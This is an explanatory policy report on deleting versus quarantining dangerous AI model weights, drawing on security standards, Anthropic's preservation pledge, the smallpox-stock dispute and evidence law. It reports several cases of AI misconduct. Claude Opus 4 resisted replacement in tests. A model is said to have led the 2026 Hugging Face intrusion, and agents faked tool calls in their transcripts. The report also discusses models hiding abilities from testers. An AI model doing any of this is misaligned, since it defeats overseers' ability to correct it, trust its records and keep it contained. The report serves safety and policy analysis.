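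In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Much of the difficulty was in protecting a model while it serves customers online, which a quarantined model doesn't do. A vault that only stores encrypted weights also doesn't need AI processors, whose internal software is hard to check. If researchers want to run the model, they will need those processors, which reintroduces some of the risk.

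Since then, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published a first version of a detailed standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, in which some connections can physically carry data in only one direction. The design also limits connectivity and makes the software hard for operators to change. These restrictions would be inconvenient for a commercial service but would suit a quarantine well. Both documents describe what a developer should build, so they are not evidence that any developer has built it.

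Existing facilities seem to fall well short of this. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that found neither AI companies nor existing data centres could stop state-level thieves from taking weights. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about the top security levels than the bottom ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. If the second group is right, quarantine can't protect a model that a major power badly wants, and deletion is the only safe choice.

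### A worked example

A simple formula can help to organise these arguments. Let p be the chance each year that someone steals or misuses the stored model, and H the harm that would follow, in dollars. Let r be the chance that others will soon build an equivalent model anyway, and V the yearly value of keeping this one, after subtracting the cost of guarding it. Deletion is the better choice when

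p × H × (1 − r) > V.

The left side is the expected harm that deletion would prevent each year. In an invented example, p is 1 per cent, H is $100 billion and r is 0.5, so the left side is 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5, or $500 million a year. Research on the model is worth $90 million a year and guarding it costs $40 million, so V is $50 million. The developer should delete the model because the left side is larger than V.

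Doubling p or H doubles the left side. But the developer is much more uncertain about some inputs than others, so it helps to vary each one over its plausible range while holding the other two fixed.

| Input | Range | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1% to 10% | $50 million to $5 billion |
| H | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $5 million to $50 billion |
| r | 0.9 to 0.1 | $100 million to $900 million |

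H has the greatest effect because nobody knows whether a stolen model would cause a costly nuisance or a catastrophe. r has little effect until it gets close to 1. When r is 0.99, the left side falls to $10 million, and there is little point in deleting the model because everyone will soon have it.

The developer has the most control over p. Rearranging the formula shows how good the storage has to be. With V at $50 million, keeping the model is worthwhile only if p is below

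V / (H × (1 − r)) = $50 million / $50 billion = 0.1 per cent,

or one successful theft in a thousand years. If stealing key shares were the only way in, the 3-of-5 scheme with independent holders would reduce p to about 0.12 per cent, which is almost good enough. With H at $1 trillion, the limit would be one theft in ten thousand years.

The historical record can't show that any storage is this secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. RAND does count at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Suppose ten developers had each guarded a closed model for three years without a theft. Even if each faced a 10 per cent risk per year, the chance of such a clean record would be about 4 per cent.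 The record would therefore be weak evidence for a risk below 10 per cent and almost no evidence for one below 0.1 per cent. The actual record is also incomplete. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks.

The formula compares one year of danger with one year of value, but leaves out the fact that deletion is permanent. A developer that keeps the model can still delete it next year. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a year of tests will clear the model, which would save the developer $500 million in retraining. Waiting is then worth an extra $150 million on average. In the original example, with p at 1 per cent, this doesn't change the answer, because the expected harm from a year's delay exceeds V by $450 million. With p at 0.12 per cent, the expected harm is about $58 million, only $8 million more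 than V, so the developer should wait.

The formula also assumes that deletion removes the whole risk. If half the risk comes from copies that the developer can't find or doesn't control, deletion prevents only $250 million of expected harm a year. The factor (1 − r) also assumes that a rival's equivalent model makes the first one harmless. But if the rival guards its model well, a thief would still want a badly guarded copy elsewhere. It would be more accurate to define r as the chance that the same harm would happen anyway. That chance depends partly on know-how, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as scattered across code, documents and people's heads. A developer therefore can't lock it up or delete it the way it can a file of weights.

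Perhaps the most important omission is that the company gets most of V while other people suffer most of H. If courts could make the company pay for only $10 billion of a $100 billion disaster, it would value deletion at $50 million instead of $500 million and would have no financial reason to delete. A company that decides alone will therefore tend to keep models that the public would want it to destroy. This is a good reason to involve outsiders in the decision, and another reason to give them key shares.

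### Anthropic's pledge to preserve its models

However, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does. It doesn't cover models that Anthropic trains but neither releases nor uses much, so the company could still delete a model that it found to be dangerous before deploying it.

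Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users become attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Some models have behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to act this way if retirement doesn't mean destruction. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

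The pledge requires Anthropic to store a model's weights, but not to keep the model available to customers. Anthropic still retires old models because keeping them available is expensive, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. It also interviews them about their use and their wishes for future models, without promising to act on the answers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that this model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Quarantining a model would also satisfy the pledge, because its weights would still exist.

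Anthropic's pledge to preserve weights overlapped for nearly four months with its commitment to delete weights that it couldn't store safely. Anthropic removed the deletion commitment in February 2026 and kept the pledge. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a full reassessment of existing models after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques, so the company knew that a released model might turn out to be more dangerous than it had thought. If, during the overlap, such a model had needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would have had to delete the weights despite its pledge, which has no exception for dangerous models, or break the deletion commitment by keeping them. A real conflict was unlikely, because Anthropic could have moved the weights to an isolated network.

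In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's pledge to preserve its models' weights but points out that it would end if the company closed. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case. A failing company that holds a dangerous model may stop paying its guards, and its creditors may want to sell the weights. A quarantine therefore needs either a named successor or an instruction to delete the model if the company fails. Some people who responded to the pledge wanted Anthropic to publish its old models instead. Mowshowitz rejects this because it would expose trade secrets and might not be good for the models. Publishing a dangerous model would also defeat the purpose of the quarantine.

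### The moral case for preservation

The moral argument for keeping weights is precautionary. Nobody knows whether an AI model can have experiences or interests. If it can, deleting its weights might wrong it irreversibly. Storage is cheap, so even a small chance of a serious wrong could justify keeping an ordinary retired model. Häggström opposes the pledge but thinks people should take this argument seriously.

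The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that current models are "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" that companies copy and discard a billion times a day, though he favours archiving weights for other reasons. His objection raises the question of what exactly would have interests. If each running conversation does, then ordinary use ends countless lives a day, and preserving the weights does nothing for them. If the interests belong to the character that appears in all of a model's conversations, deleting the weights would be more serious, because that character could never appear again. Neither view is established, but the case for preservation is much stronger on the second.

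Models' statements about their own wishes are little help in choosing between deletion and quarantine. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, the model gave mostly neutral answers. Some outsiders reported that it seemed shocked and afraid when they told it the same news. Mowshowitz is reluctant to treat either response as the model's real view, because a model's answers depend heavily on who is asking and how.

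Even if models do have interests, quarantine may not serve them. Researchers would isolate the model and run it mainly to provoke and examine its worst behaviour, which isn't obviously better for the model than deletion. Sealed storage without experiments avoids this problem but gives up most of the research value. The model's interests must also be weighed against those of the people it might harm. If theft of the weights could lead to thousands of deaths, a speculative interest in being preserved is a weak reason to accept that risk.

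Mowshowitz's more practical argument, which doesn't require models to be conscious, is that future models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones, and may behave accordingly. If developers have kept their promises, models may have less reason to resist being switched off. Häggström objects that a company that has to choose its policies so as not to provoke an AI model shouldn't have built and deployed that model. He may be right, but his objection is less helpful to a company that already has such a model. The evidence that models resist replacement comes mostly from artificial tests, and there is little evidence that a preservation pledge changes their behaviour.

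Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its pledge if a released model proves dangerous enough, and so should not have made it. His example supports a narrower conclusion, that the pledge needs an exception for models the company can't store safely. But if models do respond to such policies, an exception would give a model that expected deletion for being dangerous a reason to hide its abilities from testers. A developer could weaken that incentive by promising to quarantine the model first and delete it only if the quarantine proved inadequate. Anthropic's two commitments came close to this policy when both were in force.

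## What the smallpox dispute shows about destroying or keeping

Governments have argued since the 1980s over whether to destroy the last stocks of the smallpox virus. They set several dates for destruction, let each one pass, and have not set a new one since the last deadline in 2002. The virus differs from model weights in important ways, but few other cases show as fully what happens when the owners of something dangerous agree to destroy it later.

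### How two laboratories came to hold the virus

Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it, and about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, declared the disease eradicated. It also directed laboratories to destroy all stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, except those at one centre in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*.

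Most laboratories gave up the virus within a few years. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* counts 75 laboratories with stocks in 1975 and two by 1984, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. The Russian collection is now at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk.

In 1986 a WHO expert committee discussed a compromise for the two remaining collections of variola, the smallpox virus. Scientists would copy the virus's genes into bacterial DNA, in places where the genes would be inactive, and then destroy the live virus. Researchers could still study the genes, but nobody could catch smallpox from them. WHO originally planned to destroy the stocks in 1993 (Grant, *WHO punts on smallpox*). The committee formally recommended destruction in 1994, and the World Health Assembly agreed in 1996.

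| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the remaining stocks on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for longer, if the research is "outcome-oriented and time-limited" |
| 2007 | Hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, but agree on a date only when crucial research permits |
| 2016 | Review the research needs again and return to the question in 2019 |
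| 2024 | Keep them, with another review in 2029 or sooner |

In 1996 the Assembly set a date for destroying the virus, but by 2011 it had replaced the date with a condition. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) says that member states had to reach consensus on a date once research outcomes "crucial to an improved public health response" allowed it. A few states could therefore delay a decision indefinitely by disagreeing about what was crucial. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says that the committee, which oversees all work with the live virus, had advised this by consensus.

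### Why some scientists want to keep the virus

Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argues that variola can alter the human immune response in ways scientists have only begun to understand. Further study might require the intact virus. This resembles the argument for keeping a deceptive model because its behaviour is still unexplained. Such an argument could be made indefinitely, because there will always be more to learn about a complicated virus.

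A more practical reason is that someone else may have the virus. A US intelligence assessment concluded that Russia probably hides some for military use, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025). If a hidden stock caused an outbreak, doctors would want drugs and tests that researchers had already tried against real variola. The article adds that in 2024 a US National Academy of Sciences panel described the CDC and WHO's joint research as "urgently needed" and called for better antiviral drugs for people already infected.

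The hidden-stock argument depends on whether experiments with live virus still improve those defences. Storing variola in Atlanta does not by itself protect people from variola somewhere else. Manufacturers don't need variola to produce smallpox vaccine, because they make it from vaccinia, a related virus. In 2019, WHO estimated that the world had stockpiled 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine and thought that manufacturers could increase production.

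### Why others want to destroy it

*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, also from 2011, argues for destroying the virus on mainly political grounds. It acknowledges that a report by the US Institute of Medicine gave strong scientific reasons for keeping live virus. But it regards the approved research as largely finished, and warns that terrorists or hostile states could use the American and Russian stocks to justify their own weapons. It also argues that once the official stocks are gone, the world will know that any new case was caused deliberately.

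People's Health Movement, an international network of health campaigners, has repeatedly called for the smallpox stocks to be destroyed. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the network and two allied groups told WHO that the major review had found the research programme close to its end, so the number of projects should have been falling towards zero, but it was rising. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, cites a review that WHO commissioned in 2010 and that concluded the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

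Research can also create new dangers. American plans to genetically engineer variola alarmed many governments in 2005, according to a Third World Network briefing in People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*. WHO's rules now prohibit such engineering. An institution that keeps a dangerous object for defensive research may thus come under pressure to make it more dangerous. A developer should consider this before letting researchers retrain a quarantined model.

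Keeping the virus also raises a question of fairness. The United States and Russia kept their stocks and did the research, while every other country gave up its virus. In 2024 member states said the benefits of this research should be accessible to all. People's Health Movement doubted that vaccine would be distributed equitably in an outbreak. If the drugs and vaccines don't reach poorer countries, those countries share the risk but receive little in return.

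The risk of an accident is hard to estimate. No escape from either repository appears to have become public since 1984, which is 84 years of storage if the two sites are counted separately. Even if each site had a 1 per cent risk of an escape each year, the chance of no escapes in that time would be about 43 per cent. The record is reasonable evidence against a yearly risk above about 3.5 per cent, but it can't rule out 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, at least one escape over the next 40 years would be more likely than not. Each postponement may therefore look safe while the total risk becomes substantial.

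### What the research produced

The research has produced useful results, including tecovirimat, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in July 2018 as the first drug for treating smallpox. Nobody could test it on smallpox patients, because there are none. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) explains that researchers needed an animal that developed a similar disease before regulators could license new drugs and vaccines. Macaques infected with variola developed a bleeding form of the disease that always killed them, so the committee wanted a better model. Researchers needed live virus for this work.

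Russia approved a second drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025). Researchers also developed new diagnostic tests and safer vaccines. Some of these products proved useful against mpox, a related disease formerly called monkeypox. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths. In 2024 WHO approved one of the vaccines for purchase by international agencies and authorised another for emergency use.

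Tecovirimat has been less successful against mpox. In a large international trial it was safe but didn't shorten patients' recovery, and a study mostly of children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a similar result, according to Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn*. These trials don't show whether the drug would work against smallpox, but they are a reason for caution about a treatment that nobody can test on the disease it is for. The mpox virus has also become resistant to the drug in a few patients who needed long treatment, which supports the advisory committee's wish for another antiviral that works differently.

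These achievements don't all count in favour of keeping variola, since much of the work could have been done without it. In 2018, most members of the advisory committee thought that developing safer vaccines required no live variola beyond the studies already approved. They were divided over diagnostic tests. Most thought that developing new antiviral drugs still required live virus, so by then the scientific case for keeping it rested mainly on those drugs.

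The 2010 review and the committee don't necessarily contradict each other, because a second drug may be valuable without being essential, particularly when hundreds of millions of vaccine doses exist. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much benefit justifies a small risk of a very large disaster, which more laboratory results can't settle.

### The forgotten vials

In the summer of 2014, an FDA scientist taking inventory of a cold storage area on the US National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found boxes of old vials, as Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Discovery Prompts FDA Action Plan; Move To White Oak Unchanged* reported at the time. Some were labelled as variola. The material dated from the 1950s, so it had survived both the eradication campaign and the 1980 decision to destroy every stock outside the two official centres.

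WHO reports that tests found variola DNA in six of the 16 suspect vials, and that all six also contained virus that could still infect people. Scientists sequenced the complete genomes and identified four strains, one of them previously unknown. They then destroyed all the specimens in front of WHO safety staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses.

The discovery weakened an argument on each side. A forgotten vial could cause an outbreak by accident even if both repositories were empty, contrary to the claim in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* that any new case after destruction would have to be deliberate. Supporters of retention could no longer assume that the repositories' stocks were the only ones that mattered.

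The find supports keeping the official stocks only indirectly, though it is sometimes cited as a reason to do so. It makes an outbreak somewhat more likely, and so makes drugs and vaccines more valuable, but it doesn't show that developing them requires hundreds of samples in Atlanta and Novosibirsk. It also shows that a government can sincerely declare that it has only one stock and be wrong. An AI company could make the same mistake about an old checkpoint, and would have far more places to search.

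### Building a poxvirus from ordered DNA

The construction of horsepox, a relative of variola that doesn't infect people, also changed the argument. In *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, Noyce, Lederman and Evans (2018) reported making a live virus from synthetic DNA, using the published genome. They believed it was the first complete synthesis of a poxvirus. They had no natural sample because the only known specimen was unavailable.

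Scientists had thought this infeasible for viruses in the smallpox family, mainly because their genomes are large. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says that variola could probably be made in the same way, and that many molecular biologists could follow the published protocol. The US government and companies that sell synthetic DNA responded by considering stricter checks on orders.

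The work was meant to lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, which Lederman's company, Tonix, hoped to develop. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* points out that this plan rested on four assumptions. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the benefits didn't justify publishing a process that made smallpox easier to create. Evans has served on WHO's advisory panel and twice inspected the CDC repository, so WHO's advisers included someone who knew firsthand that a laboratory could build such a virus.

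In 2015 an independent group had already told WHO that synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. WHO recommends that no laboratory except the two repositories hold more than 20 per cent of variola's genome, and that nobody try to make live virus from DNA. Each country is supposed to write these recommendations into its own laws or safety guidelines, but they are unlikely to restrain a state that is already hiding a stock.

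Because a capable laboratory could now synthesize the smallpox virus, destroying the stocks removes less danger than it once did. But governments also give up less by destroying them, because they could make the virus again in an emergency. According to WHO, the advisory committee noted in 2021 that one country had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before reporting its first case. Weinstein treats the possibility of recreating smallpox as a reason to keep the stocks, while *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* accepts the same possibility and still argues for destroying them.

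Destroying the smallpox stocks can still prevent theft, which takes much less skill than building the virus, and laboratory accidents, which take none. The benefit therefore shrinks as synthesis gets easier for the people most likely to misuse the virus.

### How far the comparison with model weights holds

Deleting a closed model whose weights have never leaked can do more to prevent its re-creation than destroying the remaining vials of variola can now do for smallpox. Variola's genome is public, so the instructions for making the virus would still exist. A model's weights are both the dangerous object and its complete description, so erasing every copy leaves no published sequence from which to reproduce that exact model. Someone might still build a similar model, but they would need know-how, data and computing power.

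The same difference rules out the 1986 compromise for model weights. Researchers can keep variola's genes in a harmless form because a gene sequence isn't infectious until somebody makes a virus from it. A full record of a model's weights is another copy of the model, so a developer can't keep that record and also be rid of the model.

Weights are harder to control than virus samples mainly because they are easier to copy. Variola has to be grown in living cells, and doing so safely requires a maximum-containment laboratory. Anyone with access to a file of weights can duplicate it exactly with an ordinary command. Virus samples can also lose the ability to grow. By late 2003, researchers had tested 55 of VECTOR's 120 strains and could grow only 32 of them. At the CDC, they could grow 45 of the 49 isolates they tested. Any copy of the weights, even a forgotten one, works as well as the original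 for as long as someone maintains the storage.

If smallpox escaped, governments would have vaccines, two approved drugs and long experience of stopping outbreaks, but there may be no equivalent protection against a stolen model that can find software vulnerabilities or design weapons. The smallpox record is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a developer should accept by keeping such a model.

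The owners' motives also differ. Neither repository can sell its virus, yet the two governments have kept it for over 40 years. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train could earn money or give a country a military advantage, so its owner would presumably be even more reluctant to delete it.

### What a developer could copy from the smallpox system

Cutting the number of sites that hold the virus from 75 to two was the clearest success, because two sites are much easier to guard and inspect. A developer that quarantines a model should likewise decide where to keep the one surviving copy before erasing the others.

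The developer should also keep only what its researchers need. In 2003 the two repositories together had 571 strains and isolates, and researchers had tested only 104 of them to see whether they would still grow. The committee recommended destroying samples that had no scientific use, including dead virus and hybrids of variola with related viruses. The equivalent for a developer would be to keep the two or three checkpoints that a planned experiment requires and delete the hundreds of others.

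Outside inspection has worked reasonably well, though it depends on politics. WHO is supposed to inspect each repository every two years, but its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, probably partly because of the pandemic. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced. In March a group of senators asked the government whether it still accepted WHO's authority over the American stock and how it would check on Russia's. They noted in their letter (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026) that CDC staff used to take part in inspections of the Russian repository.

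WHO nevertheless inspected the CDC repository from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and, according to its summary (WHO, 2026), found no problems that needed immediate correction. The arrangement has therefore survived the withdrawal so far, but it relies on the continued consent of the two governments it is meant to check. The inspections also cover only declared stocks, and inspectors of a quarantined model would similarly miss undeclared copies.

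The review dates of 1993, 1999 and 2002 all passed without the virus being destroyed. Only the two governments could carry out the Assembly's decision, and they could keep the virus by doing nothing. A quarantine in which deletion is the default could fail in the same way if the developer has to delete the weights.

Encryption offers a way around this that wasn't available for smallpox. In the 3-of-5 scheme described earlier, outsiders hold three key shares. They could agree in advance to destroy those shares on the review date unless there is a decision to extend. Destroying them would make the model unreadable without any action by the developer, provided that no other key or copy survives. The outsiders would still have to act deliberately, but they would have no commercial reason to delay.

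Before the quarantine begins, the developer should also write down what it wants to learn. WHO did this fairly well. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* describes how WHO limited work on live variola to diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs and a safer vaccine. The committee could then judge progress on each aim and conclude that one of them no longer required the virus. The programme also set numerical targets. For example, VECTOR was to sequence 50 of its 88 remaining isolates between 2020 and 2023, according to WHO slides.

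WHO had no rule connecting these aims to destruction. When tecovirimat was approved, the committee asked for a second drug. After mpox spread, preparing for it became another reason to keep the stocks. Both aims were sensible, but no finding would have automatically ended the programme. A developer could avoid this by stating in advance which experiments justify keeping the model, and after what result or date it will delete the weights. Anyone who wanted to add a new aim would then have to persuade the outside key holders that it justified another year of risk.

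## Legal duties to keep a model

A developer may not lawfully delete a model's weights if they could be evidence in a lawsuit or investigation. This duty comes from general rules on evidence, which judges and legislators wrote with emails and account books in mind. No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a developer to store a dangerous model for its own sake. The duty to preserve evidence often begins after the model has caused harm, which is when a developer most wants to delete it.

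### When the duty begins

In US law, a company must start preserving evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. It then issues a legal hold, an instruction to staff to stop deleting anything relevant and to switch off automatic deletion.

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an influential employment case, a federal judge ruled in 2003 that a company must keep the relevant documents it has when the duty to preserve evidence begins, but not multiple identical copies. A developer could therefore keep one copy of a finished model and delete the rest. The exception for identical copies doesn't cover training checkpoints, because each one has different weights and may show how the model behaved at a different stage of training.

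Weights are clearly electronically stored information, which the federal rules on exchanging evidence define broadly enough to include any stored data. They would be irrelevant to a dispute over an unpaid cloud bill but relevant to one over what a model did and whether its developer should have foreseen it, because experts on both sides could run and test the model.

### Penalties for losing evidence

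The current version of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which took effect on 1 December 2015, sets out what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic evidence. Grimm (2015), then a federal judge, explains that the court must first find that the party should have preserved the information because it expected litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the information can't be restored or replaced through further requests for evidence. The duty to preserve comes from older case law, and the rule leaves it in place.

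The penalty then depends on harm and intent. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge may go further only if the party deleted the information to deprive its opponent of it, and can then tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the whole case against it.

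Several federal appeals courts used to hold that negligence could be enough for a jury to assume that missing evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The 2015 rule ended this for electronic information but not for physical objects. An opponent might therefore argue that a developer who shredded its disks had destroyed physical evidence, to which the stricter approach still applies in some courts. The argument seems weak because the disks matter only for the data on them.

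The rule is fairly lenient towards a developer that deletes a model for safety and says so openly. JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation* cites the drafters' notes on "reasonable steps" to show that the rule doesn't require perfection. But a developer can't claim that a deliberate deletion was an accident, so it would have to convince the judge that its purpose was safety. This could be difficult because, if a model has done something terrible, the developer has reason to delete it to avoid embarrassment in front of a jury as well as to remove the danger.

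The rule also affects the fixed deletion dates proposed for quarantined models. The 2006 version generally protected a party that lost information through "the routine, good-faith operation" of its computer systems, according to the drafters' commentary reproduced by e-Discovery Team. The present rule has no such exemption. If a lawsuit begins before the deletion date, the developer has to suspend the deletion. Outside holders of key shares would have to do the same if they knew about the case.

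### When deletion is a crime

Destroying evidence can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison under section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code (FindLaw, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*). The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, requires proof that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a "record, document, or tangible object" and intended to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The investigation need not have started if the defendant was contemplating one.

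Section 1519 would very probably cover a set of model weights. The weights are a record in the ordinary sense, and the disk that holds them fits even the Supreme Court's narrow reading of "tangible object" in *Yates v. United States* (2015). In that case, the Court overturned the section 1519 conviction of a fishing captain whose crew threw undersized grouper overboard after an inspection. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that a tangible object must be something people use to record or preserve information, which excludes fish. No court appears to have applied the section to a model.

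The intent requirement is again the main protection for a developer acting in good faith. A developer who tells investigators before deleting weights to prevent a theft is unlikely to be trying to obstruct them. But one who deletes the weights secretly the night before a subpoena arrives will have trouble proving an innocent motive, and a genuine concern about safety may not be a defence if they also intended to obstruct the investigation.

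Section 1519 covers matters before federal departments and agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Congress is not a department or agency, but section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a congressional inquiry, including by destroying documents. States have their own obstruction offences. Once a judge has ordered a company to keep something, deleting it can be contempt of court, whatever the motive.

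### Laws on keeping records about a model

AI laws contain many duties to keep records, but these concern documents about models and not the models themselves.

| Law or code | What the developer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, with a copy held by the EU representative of a non-EU developer | 10 years after release, for the representative's copy |
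| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and automatic logs | 10 years after release for documentation, at least 6 months for logs |
| EU Code of Practice | Model documentation, including old versions, and records of serious incidents | 10 years after release for documentation, at least 5 years for incidents |
| California's SB 53 | The full text of safety documents that the developer published with parts blacked out | 5 years |
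| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | The full safety protocol, with details and results of tests | As long as the model is in use, plus 5 years |

New York lawmakers later amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, so the Act's final text may differ on these periods. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A developer could delete a model and still comply with every rule in the table, and the Code of Practice even anticipates secure deletion. The RAISE Act comes closest to requiring developers to keep a model, because the version passed in 2025 called for enough detail to let outsiders repeat the developer's tests. But the detail needed was about the testing procedure, which outsiders could apply to another model.

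Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Act doesn't require providers to keep old models in case the Commission asks. A provider that deleted a model after receiving a request would be in a much worse position than one that deleted it beforehand, because it would have made the requested evaluation impossible.

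These record-keeping laws leave a gap before release, when deletion is most likely. Most of the European retention periods start at a model's release, so they hardly apply to a model deleted after internal testing. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a summary is a poor substitute for the test records. A developer that deletes a dangerous model should keep those records even if the law doesn't require it. They take up little space, are mostly much less dangerous than the weights, and may be the only remaining explanation of why the developer deleted the model.

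### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The best-known preservation order against an AI developer covered conversations rather than model weights. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper and the other publishers in the case believed that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be more likely to delete their conversations.

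The order conflicted with OpenAI's promises to its users. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations and temporary chats within 30 days. Now it had to keep those from its free, Plus, Pro and Team services, and from most business customers who used its models through their own software. The order didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu services or customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI objected that the order was too broad and forced it to break its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June. Judge Wang refused to let individual users join the case to defend their privacy.

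OpenAI kept the conversations in a separate system, which it said only a small legal and security team could access. The general order lasted about four and a half months. The parties agreed that OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

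Much of this would apply to a dangerous model. The promise to delete did not excuse OpenAI from the order, and a promise in a safety policy presumably wouldn't either. The judge was willing to accept a large loss of privacy for people outside the case to protect evidence, although a catastrophe would be far worse. Negotiation ended the duty sooner than waiting for a verdict would have. But Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the dispute over evidence continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them. These are allegations, and they concern conversation logs, so they don't establish how a court would treat deleted weights.

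### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave investigators a reason to want a particular model's weights. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Josh Hawley said the model accounted for 95 per cent of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He complained that the outside auditors had been unable to query the model.

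Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out how its agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They relied heavily on transcripts, but some agents had tampered with the record. MeriTalk reports that about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained tool calls that agents had successfully faked, so that they seemed to have run a different command from the one they ran. METR considered the faking small in scale, but it weakens the argument that a developer can safely delete a model once it has saved the logs.

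Investigators could put the model in situations similar to the attack hundreds of times and measure how often it breaks out or fakes a command. They could not replay the attack exactly, because a model's output usually involves some chance and depends on the instructions, tools and other agents around it. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The experts could run those models only if the developers still had the weights.

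Logs may become less useful as models change. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether new technical features of GPT-6 Astra would affect record-keeping about its agents' actions and reasoning. Safety researchers had warned that these features could make such actions and reasoning harder to investigate in future. If a model does more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, its weights become more important as evidence.

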